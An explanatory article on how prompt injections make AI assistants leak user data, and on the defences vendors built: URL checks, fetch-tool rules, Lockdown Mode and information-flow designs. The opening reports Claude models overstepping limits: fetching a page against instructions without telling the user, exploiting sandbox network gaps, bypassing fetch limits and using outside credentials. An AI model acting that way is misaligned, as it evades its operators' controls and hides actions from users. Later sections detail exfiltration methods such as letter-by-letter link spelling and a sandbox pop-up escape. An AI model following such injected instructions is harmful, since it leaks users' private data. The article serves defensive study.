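Agents also get around restrictions when no attacker is involved. When Anthropic monitored Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. In one case, Claude had instructions not to fetch web pages with terminal commands if the approved tool failed. It reasoned that the rule would be absurd in this situation, fetched the page anyway and did not tell the user. In another case, an earlier version of the model tried to search the web from inside a sandbox by exploiting a network weakness that had existed in some training environments,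 but failed because this sandbox didn't have it.

The two cases ended differently because the model could argue against a written rule, but a properly closed network path stopped the request regardless of what the model had concluded.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) adds cases in which Claude reached data for which a website required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its fetch tool. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Claude was pursuing its assigned tasks, not stealing for anyone, but an outsider could inject an instruction that makes it use the same techniques on their behalf.

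Anthropic sharply reduced its models' use of files and credentials from outside a sandbox as the models became more capable, so newer models need not be worse in this respect. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks were impossible to complete without escaping. Mythos 5 used outside files or credentials in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and the November 2026 model, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%.

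That is the best evidence for the optimists' view, but Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was in a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently with real contracts.

### What attackers gain from capable models

Most of the leaks in ChatGPT, Copilot and Cowork also depended on a conventional software flaw, and models are now good at finding those. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities. The model may partly remember these from its training, so the figure may overstate its ability to find new ones. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead offers better evidence. He says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery results in scans of the Firefox browser.

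Mozilla used the model to repair its product. Defenders have an advantage in this kind of work because Microsoft can scan Copilot's source code and OpenAI can scan its sandbox, while outsiders have to probe both remotely. Anthropic also restricts Mythos to organisations it has verified and blocks high-risk requests in Fable, the public version of the same model. But the advantage helps little if a vendor takes months to repair what it finds, as Microsoft did with several of the Copilot flaws.

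Developers' restrictions on misuse must also work. In tests without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison. Stopping criminal customers from misusing this model therefore depends largely on the filters around it.

Nasr and colleagues found that skilled human attackers often beat automated methods, and Dziemian and colleagues found that a few participants produced a disproportionate share of the attacks in their contest. In one template, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation and offered it a fake control panel. With only small changes, this template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and all the successful attacks that used it came from one participant. Once a skilled person finds such a template, others can copy it without understanding it, and a language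 model can adapt it to each target.

### Attempts and confirmed thefts

Contest results measure what is possible in simulated scenarios with simulated data, not how often criminals try to steal real documents or how often they succeed. Google and the security company Forcepoint found injections in the wild in April 2026, which is evidence that people outside research laboratories plant them. To confirm a theft, however, investigators would have to show that an agent read and followed the injected text, and that the data reached the attacker.

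The disclosures about ChatGPT, Copilot and Cowork do not identify any customer who lost documents this way. Such thefts may be rare, since ordinary phishing still works and needs less preparation. They may also go unnoticed. Participants in the 2026 contest produced 8,648 successful attacks, and in nearly every scenario an attack counted as successful only if the agent gave the user an innocent-looking answer.

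Assistant vendors are in the best position to find out whether more capable models leak less, because they hold the logs of what their agents read and where the data went. They could search those logs for malicious texts that their filters missed, and publish how many they found and how many led to an outgoing request.

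## Rules on which web addresses an assistant may open

Every model in Gray Swan's two contests followed some injected instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore also use ordinary software to check web addresses before an assistant opens them. OpenAI's software looks for the address in an index of public pages, while Anthropic's checks whether the address came from the user or from a web search. Both rules stop a manipulated assistant from writing stolen text into an address, but an attacker may still learn something by seeing which permitted address the assistant opens.

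Stolen text usually goes at the end of an address, which can carry extra details to a site's server. For instance, a server might respond to a request for example.com/prices?item=4180 by showing item 4180. An assistant that follows a supplier's injected instructions could request the same address with a competitor's price in place of the item number, and the supplier would find that price in the server's log.

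### Why trusting whole sites is too coarse

Letting the assistant open only well-known sites does not reliably prevent data theft. The demonstrations against Superhuman and Claude Cowork showed that outsiders can collect data on such sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that many legitimate sites have redirects, which forward visitors to another site. A check of only the first site will approve a link that redirects to the attacker's server.

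Anthropic's website had an open redirect, which forwards visitors to any address. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* reports that the security company Oasis found it, and that Google Ads checked only the site name in an advertiser's link. An attacker could therefore have bought an advertisement that seemed to lead to Claude but sent people elsewhere. *The Read-Only Lie*, by the blogger dyb, lists the redirect as fixed.

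A strict list also interferes with ordinary browsing, because people visit many sites besides the most popular ones. OpenAI expects that frequent warnings would teach users to click through them.

### OpenAI's link check

OpenAI's check, which it calls Safe Url, judges the exact address instead of the site. OpenAI described it in January 2026:

1. ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, for example to open an article or display an image.
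2. The software looks for that exact address in an index. A crawler, a program that scans public web pages, builds the index without access to users' conversations or accounts.
3. If the address is in the index, ChatGPT loads it.
4. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning and waits for a decision.

An address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain anything the user told ChatGPT. This also solves most of the redirect problem, because if the address contains no private data, a redirect can't pass any on, wherever it leads.

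The check is designed for cases where an attacker can put instructions in front of ChatGPT and ChatGPT may follow them. It is meant to stop the agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the address itself. OpenAI says the check does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. OpenAI also says the check covers page visits and bookmarks in its browser, Atlas, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer research tasks.

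OpenAI took almost three years to arrive at its current check on web addresses. Johann Rehberger, who later found the upload route out of Claude's code environment, recounts the history in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. He told OpenAI in early 2023 that data could leak through image addresses. OpenAI added a first check that December but did not explain how it decided that an address was safe. Rehberger found ways around the check and noticed that the Mac and iPhone apps lacked it entirely. He calls the new version a significant improvement but warns that OpenAI developers may not know about it and may leave it out of a feature.

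The check also inconveniences users, because a private link to a shared file or a page published an hour ago will probably not be in the index, even if it is harmless.

### Anthropic's rule for Claude's fetch tool

Claude opens web pages with a tool called web fetch. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, says that Claude may not construct addresses itself. In the version from before July 2026, Claude could open an address only if it had already appeared in a user message, in the output of a tool run by the developer's software, or in the results of an earlier web search or fetch. Claude could not open an address that appeared only in the output of code it ran in its sandbox.

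This rule needs no index, and it lets the user paste in a private link. It works only if attackers can't place their own addresses where the software looks for permitted ones. When Anthropic released the tool to developers in September 2025, Willison pointed out that many applications insert untrusted text, such as an incoming email, into the "user message". The tool would then treat an attacker's address as the user's. He still thought the ban on constructed addresses gave good protection, because common attacks rely on the model adding private data to an address.

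Developers can also cap the number of fetches, which is unlimited by default, or permit only certain sites. Anthropic warns that some risk remains and advises against using the tool where Claude handles both untrusted text and sensitive data.

### How Paul got Claude to spell out his name

*The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes a way to get data past this rule in Claude's ordinary chat product. Paul demonstrated it with his own data. He had not uploaded a document, but Claude adds a summary of the user's recent conversations to every new chat, and that summary was available to steal.

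Paul first asked Claude to open an address on his server that ended with his name, but the tool blocked the request. The tool did let Claude follow links on pages it had already opened, so Paul built a page with one link for each letter of the alphabet and later added one for a hyphen. Each link led to another page with the same choices, which his server generated on request. To spell "ayush-paul", Claude opened the address ending in "a", then the one ending in "ay", and so on for ten fetches. The tool allowed each fetch because the address had appeared on the previous page.

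Claude had cooperated because the user asked it to, but getting it to do the same for an attacker took more work. Simple injections were unreliable, and a story about a loyalty scheme failed. Paul succeeded with a coffee shop's website and a fake security check from Cloudflare, a company that protects many sites from automated visitors. The fake check required AI assistants to identify their users before entering. As Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains, the server could recognise Claude and show people a normal website, so a user looking at the page would have seen nothing wrong.

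Paul's server received his name, employer and hometown. According to dyb, Paul had never told Claude his hometown, and Claude had inferred it from the name of a hackathon at his high school. A model that draws better inferences can leak facts that aren't in any of the user's documents.

Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, and it did not pay Paul a reward. It then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. Claude can still open addresses that the user entered or that its search tool returned, but no others (Willison, 2026). This makes Claude less useful for reading a manual spread over many linked pages. As a compromise, dyb suggests allowing links on sites that the user names in the conversation. That would not protect someone who asks Claude to summarise the coffee shop's website, because the user would have named the attacker's site.

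### How much a choice of link reveals

If all the links on a page are equally likely, choosing one of N links carries log₂ N bits of information. For 26 letters, that is

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits per fetch

With 26 letters to choose from, a ten-letter name takes ten fetches and reveals about 47 bits. Paul's pages also offered a hyphen, which made 27 choices, or 4.75 bits per fetch. dyb estimates that the three stolen facts came to about 30 characters, or about 143 bits in total.

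The DNS lookups in the ChatGPT example carried 1,120 bits each, more than 200 times as much. The 450-word contract summary took 20 lookups in that example, but would take about 2,800 fetches if Claude spelled it out letter by letter. A rule against constructed addresses makes long texts very slow to steal, and thousands of visits to one site would be easy to spot in a log.

Shorter series are harder to recognise. A detector could look for consecutive addresses on one site that are each one character longer than the last, as dyb proposes. An attacker could avoid that pattern by giving the linked pages random names of equal length. Counting visits to an unfamiliar site would work better, though it would also flag ordinary research.

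An assistant can leak a short secret by opening a single page. Suppose the dishonest supplier wants to know the lowest price a competitor has offered the purchasing manager. The supplier could publish a page with 1,000 links, one for each whole-euro price up to €1,000, and have the assistant open the one that matches. That choice carries about 10 bits, enough to reveal the price, so limiting the number of fetches would not help. Anthropic's fix blocks this version of the attack because Claude can no longer follow links on the supplier's page. Choosing among search results could still reveal something, but the attacker would have to get many of their own pages into the same set of results.

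### The same leak in ChatGPT

The security company Radware had used this method against ChatGPT months before Paul's disclosure. After an earlier attack, OpenAI had made ChatGPT open addresses exactly as provided. So in *ZombieAgent*, Radware's researchers provided a ready-made address for each letter and digit, plus one for spaces, and ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled the secret. Radware reported the flaw in September 2025 and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, according to BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT connectors to steal data*. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that ChatGPT then opened links from emails only under certain conditions, including that the link appeared in a well-known public index.

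An index makes the method harder to use but doesn't prevent it. Rehberger notes that OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its paper on the link check. Anyone with a fairly large blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit. The attacker only has to specify in the injected text which page stands for which character. With thousands of indexed pages, an attacker could assign some to whole words.

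But Paul's branching site would fail against the index, because covering every ten-character combination of 27 symbols would take 27¹⁰ (about 206 trillion) pages, and no crawler will have recorded them all. The attacker has to use a limited set of pages and reuse some of them.

Rehberger's two proposals take advantage of this. ChatGPT could store each page for a few minutes and reuse the copy, or it could refuse to open the same address twice in a session. Either way, the attacker's server would see each address only once. With one page per character, "ayush-paul" would arrive without its second "a" and second "u". (ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode relies on cached pages more broadly.)

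An attacker could get around both proposals by assigning several pages to each character. A site with 1,000 indexed pages could assign 27 to each of the 36 characters. The price list needs no repeat visits, so if the crawler had indexed its 1,000 linked pages, neither proposal would protect the competitor's price. Both proposals still make longer thefts more difficult and take little effort to implement. Rehberger had not tested whether OpenAI already uses them.

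### What an unprotected agent sends out

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent without such rules leaks data and how often its answer reveals the leak. The researchers, who work at eBay, built a test agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model they ran on their own equipment. The user always asked the agent to summarize a web page. The agent fetched the page automatically, and its context contained made-up secrets such as an API key.

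The researchers put the attacker's instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and the instruction told it to send the secret in one request or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of the successful attacks, its answer to the user looked harmless. The agent never contacted that server in 120 control runs with ordinary pages.

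Splitting the secret across several requests made the attack less reliable but harder for a filter to detect. Averaged over the study's configurations, the agent contacted the server in 99% of runs when it had to send one request and in 77% when it had to send pieces. The first request contained detectable sensitive data in 96.7% of single-request runs and 26.3% of split runs. The study reports a lower figure, 15.8%, for the first three requests of a split attack combined. Under the study's own definition, that figure can't be lower, because the first three requests include the first, so it is uncertain how much splitting helps an attack evade a filter.

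Lan and colleagues then tested several defences against one of the simplest versions of the attack, which had succeeded every time. A written rule telling the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced the success rate to 67%. Tags marking the page as untrusted had no effect by themselves, and combining them with the rule left the success rate at 57%. When software limited the agent to a list of permitted sites, the agent still tried to send the data in all 30 runs, but the software blocked every attempt. This was an easy test of the list because the attacker's site was clearly not on it.

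The agent made no attempts when a filter that looks for random-seeming text, such as API keys, was on. This result is harder to explain. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such text because of the monitoring, but a filter that acts only after the model has written a request should not affect whether it writes one.

The 88.1% is not an estimate for ChatGPT or Claude, because the model tested was small, had few instructions about security, and had the secret directly in front of it. Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they did not test any, and Gray Swan's much larger contests found only a weak link between capability and vulnerability. The 95% is more useful to defenders because it shows how little an agent's final answer may reveal about what it sent. Lan and colleagues did not test a ban on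 constructed addresses, but it would have stopped the attacks they describe, including the split ones, because the agent had to write part of the secret into each address.

### Links that other software opens

A rule in the assistant's fetch tool has no effect when the assistant writes an address in its answer and another program opens it. Copilot's rendered images leaked data this way. Messaging apps can also leak data when they fetch a linked page to show a preview.

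PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* showed that link previews can leak private data from OpenClaw, an agent that takes instructions through apps such as Telegram. A prompt injection made the agent reply with a link containing private data. Telegram fetched the page to build a preview, which sent the data to the server before the user could decide whether to click. OpenClaw's default Telegram settings allowed this. PromptArmor found that turning off link previews in OpenClaw's configuration stopped the leak. Users who do this lose only a thumbnail and a short description.

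Willison (2024) described the same risk in Slack two years before Paul's attack. Slack lets apps turn off link previews for messages they post, so the agent's developer can close this route without waiting for every user to change a setting. A company that connects an agent to a chat service can test whether links are still fetched automatically by having the agent post a unique link to a server the company owns, then checking the server's log for a request before anyone clicks.

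The address rules also don't prevent data theft through DNS lookups from a sandbox or file uploads through a permitted API. They are worth having because assistants open web pages so often, but each remaining route needs its own control.

### Whether users read the warnings

When OpenAI's software can't find an address in its index, it may let the user decide whether to open the link. It displays the address with a warning that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation, and the user can then copy or open it. In its two posts about the system, OpenAI doesn't say how often people open the link despite the warning.

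Many users will probably approve the request. Claude Code's users approved nearly all of its requests, and someone in the middle of a task wants the page to load. Lan and colleagues also doubt that users can tell a legitimate request from a malicious one that claims to verify a connection. OpenAI says that in some cases it shows users the information that would be sent, which helps them decide more than a long address does. Users get no warning if the assistant spells out a secret by opening pages that are already in the index.

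OpenAI's other response, telling the agent to try a different website, doesn't require anyone to be watching. The agent will sometimes use a worse source or fail to finish the task, but for a task that runs overnight, that is still better than a warning nobody will see until morning. Warnings make more sense when the user asked for a particular page and can recognise its address.

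## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, switches off or limits most functions that contact the outside world. Users lose live web pages, long research reports and agents, but an injected instruction has far fewer ways to send a document out. OpenAI's link check, by contrast, lets ChatGPT keep browsing and checks each address before ChatGPT opens it. In November 2026, Check Point Research published a way around Lockdown Mode that used a function the mode had left on. OpenAI had already fixed the flaw.

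### From executives to free accounts

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February. OpenAI meant it for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and considered it unnecessary for most users. At first, only the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans included it. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to business accounts that customers set up without OpenAI's sales staff.

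OpenAI calls the restrictions deterministic, meaning that fixed rules apply whatever the model has read. Willison (2026) praised this approach when the mode became available for personal accounts. He wrote that it targets the part of the lethal trifecta that lets data out, and that it doesn't leave the decision about what gets through to an AI system that an attacker could deceive.

### What the mode switches off

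In late October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* listed six restrictions. The affected functions include agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates websites on the user's behalf, and Canvas, a pane beside the chat for editing text and code.

| Function | In Lockdown Mode | Exit this closes |
|---|---|---|
| Live web browsing | Cached pages only | Web requests that carry data in the address or in the choice of page |
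| Images in answers | May not appear; none from the web | Image requests that a browser sends automatically |
| Deep Research | Off | Web requests during a long search that nobody supervises |
| Agent mode | Off | Forms, messages and uploads on websites |
| Network access from Canvas | Users cannot approve it | Requests sent by code that ChatGPT wrote |
| File downloads for analysis | Off | Download addresses that carry data |

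Cached browsing is stricter than the link check, which still lets an attacker work out a secret from the order in which ChatGPT opens indexed pages. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of pages, and according to OpenAI no live request leaves the network it controls. The attacker's server therefore receives no requests that would reveal the order. But search results may be out of date or missing.

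OpenAI could have adopted the image rule years earlier. Its first fix for leaks through images checked whether each image was safe instead of blocking all images from outside sites, which Willison (2023) found a bit weird. Outside Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT still automatically loaded images from pages it had summarised, according to research by the security company Permiso that Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) covered in June.

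The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data with hidden instructions* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on Deep Research that Radware published in 2025, before ZombieAgent. In the demonstration, a user asked Deep Research to analyse the day's HR emails. One email contained hidden instructions to take personal data from another, encode it and open a web address containing it, and to keep trying if the first attempt failed. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's firewall could not have caught it. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

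Users can normally approve network access for code that ChatGPT has written, but the Canvas restriction removes that choice. Claude Code's users readily approved commands, so removing the approval prompt probably protects people better than rewording it.

### What the mode leaves open

Injected text can still reach the model through a cached page or an uploaded file and distort the answer.

Turning on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT does not change the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own settings. A developer who works on confidential files in Codex has to restrict it separately.

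The mode also doesn't change file uploads, conversation sharing, or whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models. Its listed restrictions don't include links in answers, so the link check still matters when a user clicks one.

Lockdown Mode leaves the Python sandbox available for uploaded files. OpenAI announced the mode a week before it finished fixing the DNS leak from that sandbox, and none of the mode's six restrictions mentions DNS lookups. A user who switched it on during that week may have been no safer from the leak.

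People with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, for example to do a quick web search. An attacker could exploit this by injecting an instruction that makes ChatGPT tell the user a document will only open with Lockdown Mode off. In a managed workspace, where an administrator assigns the mode through a role, a workspace owner has to remove the person from that role to lift the restrictions.

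### Why writing to an app is riskier than reading from it

The rules for connected apps depend on the account type. On personal and self-serve business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks apps from accessing outside services live or changing anything in them when this would conflict with its protections. ChatGPT's personal finance and shopping-agent features are unavailable. Mint's *Why OpenAI is disabling ChatGPT web access to fight prompt injection attacks* adds that, at the June release, turning on the mode automatically disabled Developer Mode.

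In managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps and which actions within them remain available, because some essential work depends on them. OpenAI ranks the choices for administrators in two classes and offers no low-risk class:

- High risk, not recommended: any action in an untrusted app, and write actions in a trusted app if outsiders might see the result.
- Medium risk, to be used with caution: reading from a trusted app, searching an index that the administrator manages, and write actions whose results only trusted people can see.

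A write action sends an email, adds a comment or changes a file. FutureFive's *OpenAI unveils Lockdown Mode to counter prompt attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI treats these actions as riskier because they create a side effect someone can observe. Suppose the purchasing manager's company shares a folder with its suppliers, and an injected instruction makes ChatGPT put a competitor's price in a comment there. A supplier can then see the price by opening the folder. If ChatGPT only reads a file there, the supplier sees no change, and the request goes to a storage provider that already holds the company's files.

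Reading from an app can leak data to an operator the company doesn't trust, because the operator can see whatever the model puts in a search phrase. For example, if a supplier offered its product catalogue as a ChatGPT app, an injected instruction could make the model include a rival supplier's price in a search.

Administrators may find it hard to judge who can see the result of a write action. A calendar entry is visible only to colleagues until somebody invites a guest, and changing one setting can make a shared document public. Administrators would have to notice such changes even when they happen months after the action was approved.

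Data that ChatGPT reads from a trusted app can also be stolen through another channel. ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko* reports a demonstration that Check Point published in September 2026. Different users' ChatGPT sandboxes were isolated from one another, but all could reach the same internal OpenAI server for software packages. Check Point found that one account could write information into the server's records and another could read it. A hidden task made ChatGPT fetch data from the victim's Gmail and leave it on the server for the attacker. The only visible sign was a small notice that ChatGPT had accessed Gmail. OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the server out of use.

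A rule that keeps requests inside OpenAI's network would not have stopped that transfer by itself, because the data moved from one customer to another within the network. Leaving Gmail disconnected would have helped regardless of how the data left.

### A clinic that summarises laboratory results

At a clinic that uses ChatGPT for Healthcare, the administrator might place the staff who handle laboratory results in a Lockdown Mode role and enable no apps for them.

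Lockdown Mode doesn't affect most of the clinic's work. A nurse can still upload a PDF of blood results and ask for a summary, upload last year's report as well and ask for a comparison, or have ChatGPT draft a letter in plain language. ChatGPT can also still run calculations on an uploaded spreadsheet. The clinic should test whether charts still appear, since the mode may suppress images in answers.

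Lockdown Mode does more to hinder work that depends on outside information. ChatGPT can search cached pages for what a raised value means, but it may miss a guideline that changed last week. It can't prepare a Deep Research report on a rare condition or log in to the laboratory's website to collect new results. If a reference table is available only as a download, the nurse has to download the file and upload it to ChatGPT.

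To let ChatGPT email the finished letter to patients, the administrator would have to enable a write action that sends text outside the clinic, the kind OpenAI advises against. Restricting recipients to approved domains wouldn't help much, because attackers use the same public email services as patients. It is safer for the nurse to read the letter before sending it from the clinic's own system.

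Lockdown Mode does not prevent wrong answers. Hidden text in a PDF that a patient brings from an outside laboratory could make ChatGPT describe a dangerous potassium level as normal. No data would be stolen, but the patient could miss urgent treatment, so somebody at the clinic still has to compare the important values with the original.

To check a new guideline, a doctor with a personal account might sensibly leave the patient's results in a locked chat and open a second chat with Lockdown Mode off. But the mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, which can carry information from one chat to another, so the doctor would need to turn memory off too. Paul's attack on Claude stole this kind of remembered information.

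### The bypass through the HTML preview

ChatGPT can write a web page and show a working preview of it in the chat. Web pages can contain code, so OpenAI confines the preview to a sandbox in the user's browser or desktop app, separate from the Python sandbox on OpenAI's servers. The preview cannot read the app's cookies or stored data, and it needs the user's consent to contact outside sites.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes how Check Point Research escaped the sandbox. ChatGPT intercepted the preview's direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's underlying permissions still allowed pop-up windows to escape it. The researchers bypassed the interception and opened a pop-up window. Neither the sandbox nor Lockdown Mode restricted what ran in that window. An attacker could start the process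 with a malicious prompt, a custom GPT or a shared chat.

In the most serious demonstration, a malicious custom GPT sent chat messages to an outside server while the user was talking to it. According to Infocom, this happened in the desktop app, without the user clicking or approving anything. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* identifies the program as ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop app, which OpenAI will close on 30 January 2027. Its built-in browser let pages open windows without any user action, which browsers usually require. The underlying technique also worked outside that app.

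The researchers also used the pop-up to show a fake ChatGPT update. The victim still had to click to download the malicious file, but the pop-up had ChatGPT's icon and appeared in a program the victim trusted.

On 18 September 2026, OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had removed the permissions that made the attack possible. The researchers tried again, confirmed that their method no longer worked, and published about seven weeks later. Infocom notes that the research does not document any mass theft of real conversations, and none of the press reports names a victim. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* refers in its headline to access to the "entire chat history", which is more than Check Point showed could be stolen.

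OpenAI was right to remove the permission to open windows, because this blocks every way of opening one. If it had intercepted only one method, attackers could have looked for another. Lockdown Mode has a similar weakness because it works from a list of functions to switch off. The list covered the tools ChatGPT uses to reach the web but missed a preview pane on the user's own device. Showing web code as plain text in Lockdown Mode would close that pane altogether and would hardly affect a clinic that uses ChatGPT to summarise blood results.

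Customers were slightly better able to defend themselves here than against the DNS leak, because a pop-up in a desktop app sends its requests from the employee's computer. A company that lets office computers contact only approved sites could have blocked those requests, or at least found them in its logs.

### Other flaws in preview panes

A second company, Parameter, found a different flaw in the same preview component. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) describes how Parameter's researchers combined an HTML preview with a formula editor that accepted messages from other windows without properly checking where they came from. When someone opened a shared ChatGPT link, the attacker's code ran as if it were part of ChatGPT's site. It could list the victim's chats, including ones never shared, and send parts of them to an outside server.

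The first version of the attack required a click on the preview, but a later one required only opening the link. Parameter tested it between its own accounts and found no evidence that anyone had used it against real users. Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October, and OpenAI had blocked the attack by 26 October.

Coding assistants also have preview browsers, which show developers the website the agent is building. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports October 2026 findings by Forever Security on five such products. In Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop, a file in a malicious project could read other files on the computer once the developer clicked a link to it. On Forever's test machine, the attack collected login keys and access tokens and sent them out. Cursor and GitHub Copilot had other flaws, which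 their makers fixed in October. Codex and VS Code had no fix as of 29 October, so opening projects from strangers in either one is risky.

### Optional protection or safe defaults

OpenAI argues that the mode should be optional because most people would lose more than they gained from it. Much of ChatGPT's usefulness comes from live search, and few users hold documents that a skilled attacker wants. In a post quoted by Willison, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, said that losing some functions is worthwhile for people whose position, work or data puts them at higher risk. A strict default might also achieve little if annoyed users turned it off permanently.

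Willison concludes that if ChatGPT needs a special mode to limit data theft, its ordinary settings do not give robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI partly concedes this, saying that some network functions carry risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address.

For people who use those functions, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and Codex. In Codex, the label appears on the screen where a developer switches on internet access, with an explanation of what changes, what could go wrong and when access is appropriate. A warning works better there than in the middle of a task, because the developer is already thinking about the permission. But the developer can't tell from the label what a manipulated agent will later send. OpenAI says it will remove a label once safeguards have improved enough for general use, but its announcement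 doesn't include a test that a function must pass first.

The dispute over coding assistants shows how little protection a warning can provide. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because their products ask developers whether they trust a project before opening it. (Anthropic did accept a report that Noma Security filed a day after Forever's.) Gal Weizman, who wrote up Forever's research, replied that the tools are unusable without that trust, so everyone grants it. He has a point, because when a product works only after the user says yes, that answer is weak evidence that the user has weighed the risk.

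Optional protection also depends on people recognising that they need it. An executive at a prominent company may have a security team to switch on Lockdown Mode. A nurse with a folder of blood results or a purchasing manager with 4,000 contracts may never have opened the security settings, even though their documents are just as useful to a thief.

The choice could differ by function. OpenAI could block remote images and escaping pop-ups for everyone, since few people would miss them. Live browsing is much harder to give up, so ChatGPT could instead turn on Lockdown Mode when a user uploads a file or connects a mailbox, and offer to turn it off for that chat with the existing single-chat switch.

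Even this would irritate people, because many uploads are harmless. Someone who has to unlock the web every time they upload a recipe will soon do it without thinking, even when they upload a confidential contract. To avoid that, the software would have to identify which text is confidential and which came from a stranger, and restrict ChatGPT only when a conversation contains both.

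## Designs that track where data may flow: CaMeL and FIDES

Information-flow control can leave an assistant unrestricted until confidential text and a stranger's text come together. Software labels each piece of data, updates the labels when data mix, and checks them before the assistant acts. The method dates from the 1970s, and two designs from 2025 apply it to AI agents. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes CaMeL. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, describes FIDES, which was developed at Microsoft.

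Both designs are meant to keep a model from sending data to the wrong person even when a prompt injection fools it.

### Labels and rules

Each piece of data carries two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, which for an email Costa and colleagues take to be the sender and recipients. The trust label, which researchers call integrity, records whether an outsider could have written or altered the data.

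When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind:

readers of the result = readers of the first ∩ readers of the second

The symbol ∩ means that only people on both lists remain. The result counts as trusted only if both pieces were trusted. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a model used for a reply, so the software gives the reply the combined label of the whole context. As a conversation goes on, its labels can therefore become stricter but not looser.

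Before each tool call, the software applies one or both of two rules:

- Trusted action: the agent may take an action with consequences only if the context contained no untrusted text when the model chose the action.
- Permitted flow: the agent may send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers.

Calls that only read data usually need no check. The permitted-flow rule alone would still let an injection trigger a message, but only to people allowed to read it. The trusted-action rule alone lets users send confidential data anywhere, on the assumption that they intend to.

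### A contract, an email and a blocked message

Suppose the purchasing manager asks an agent to compare a new supplier's emailed offer with the current supplier's contract and send a summary to the company's lawyer. Only the manager and the lawyer may read the contract. The email contains hidden instructions to send the contract price to the new supplier.

| Step | Label of the new item | Label of the whole context afterwards |
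|---|---|---|
| 1. The manager makes the request | Trusted; anyone may read it | Trusted; anyone |
| 2. The agent reads the contract | Trusted; manager and lawyer | Trusted; manager and lawyer |
| 3. The agent reads the email | Untrusted; manager and new supplier | Untrusted; manager only |
| 4. The model proposes a message to the new supplier | Untrusted; manager only | Untrusted; manager only |

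In step 3, the manager is the only person on both lists of readers, and the email makes the whole context untrusted. The message in step 4 inherits these labels. It breaks the trusted-action rule because the model chose to send it after reading untrusted text, and it breaks the permitted-flow rule because the new supplier is not a permitted reader. The software blocks the message without recognising the injection, so wording the injection better would not have helped the supplier.

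However, the software would also block the summary for the lawyer, so the agent couldn't do what the manager asked. The context is just as untrusted for that message, and the lawyer never received the supplier's email.

A company that marked the contract untrusted, because the current supplier drafted parts of it, would run into the problem a step earlier.

CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison proposed the basic split in 2023, with one model that plans and can use tools and another that reads untrusted text and has no tools.

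### CaMeL's program and interpreter

CaMeL's planner sees the user's request but not the documents. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that builds on the design, explains that the planner writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python. For the manager, the program would fetch the contract and the email, have the reader compare them, and send the answer to the lawyer. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program, calls the tools, and stores the reader's answers as variables.

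The supplier's hidden instructions reach only the reader, which can't send anything. They could make the reader write a false summary, but the planner has already set the recipient.

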